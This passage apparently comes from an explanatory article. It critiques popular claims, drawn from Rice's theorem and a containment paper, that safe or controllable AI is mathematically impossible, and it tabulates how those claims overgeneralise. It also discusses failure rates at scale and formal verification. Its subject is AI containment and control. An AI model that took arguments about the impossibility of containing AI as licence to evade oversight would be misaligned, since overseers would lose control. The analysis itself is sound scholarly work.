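| From every case to any case | No algorithm can tell whether a given AI will harm people | "not logically possible to know whether a computer program will stop or loop forever" (Mind Matters) |
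| From one method to all methods | Nobody can guarantee that a given AI is safe | "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI" (Max Planck Society) |
| From certifying to building | Nobody can build an absolutely safe AI | "the impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI" (the October article, translated) |
| From "no guarantee" to "no safety" | Nobody can build a safe AI | "impossible for us to be absolutely sure either way, which means it's not containable" (Nield) |

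The easiest change to make by accident is from "no method works for every case" to "no method works for any case". The first claim doesn't imply the second, or even that there is one case no method can solve. Readers may also reasonably take "whether a program halts" to mean one particular program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Nield correctly explains the difference between some specific programs and every possible program, but conflates them two paragraphs later.

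The shift from one method to others is harder to notice because the word "control" covers many methods. The containment proof is about predicting harm before a program runs, and it doesn't cover stopping a program partway or choosing to build one whose safety has been proved. Mishra names the method in the claim that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", but a reader who forgets the words "using RLHF" will remember a broader claim.

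Rice's theorem is about checking programs that already exist, so it can't support a headline about "creating" safe ones. Lacking an absolute guarantee of safety also doesn't make something unsafe. Nobody can be absolutely sure that a particular lift will never fall, yet most lifts are safe. Arvan's essay on unpredictable AI makes a similar inference when it concludes that nobody can reliably align an AI because tests can't exclude every misaligned function.

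### When a short warning is fair

Many of these authors state the limits of their results clearly. Alfonseca and colleagues accept a small error rate in practice, Armstrong and Mindermann tell readers not to despair, and Yao denies having declared alignment impossible. But far more people read a paper's title than its fourth section, and authors choose their own titles. CSER partly blames the containment paper itself for the coverage, calling its conclusions "not clearly explained". An accurate statement such as "No program can check every program for harm" would also fit in a headline.

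A blunt warning is fair when somebody has promised what the theorem rules out. For example, if a company sold software that it claimed could tell whether any given program was safe, it would be accurate to call the product "mathematically impossible."

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop AI development, has called for a halt until the alignment problem "has been solved". Großmann objects that this treats alignment as something people can finish, after which development can safely resume. Großmann also argues that even very rare failures add up when people use a system constantly. If an AI fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails about 1,000 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does, which could range from the nuisance of a wrong train time to the catastrophe of an engineered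 pandemic.

The same warning does not apply when a developer claims something narrower, such as a proof that one program never performs a certain act. A critic then has to find a mistake in the proof or show that the act was the wrong thing to worry about. A false slogan can also do harm. CSER pointed out in 2021 that if the popular reading of the containment paper were right, people would have to withdraw money and effort from formal verification. Five years later, that field produced the machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries.
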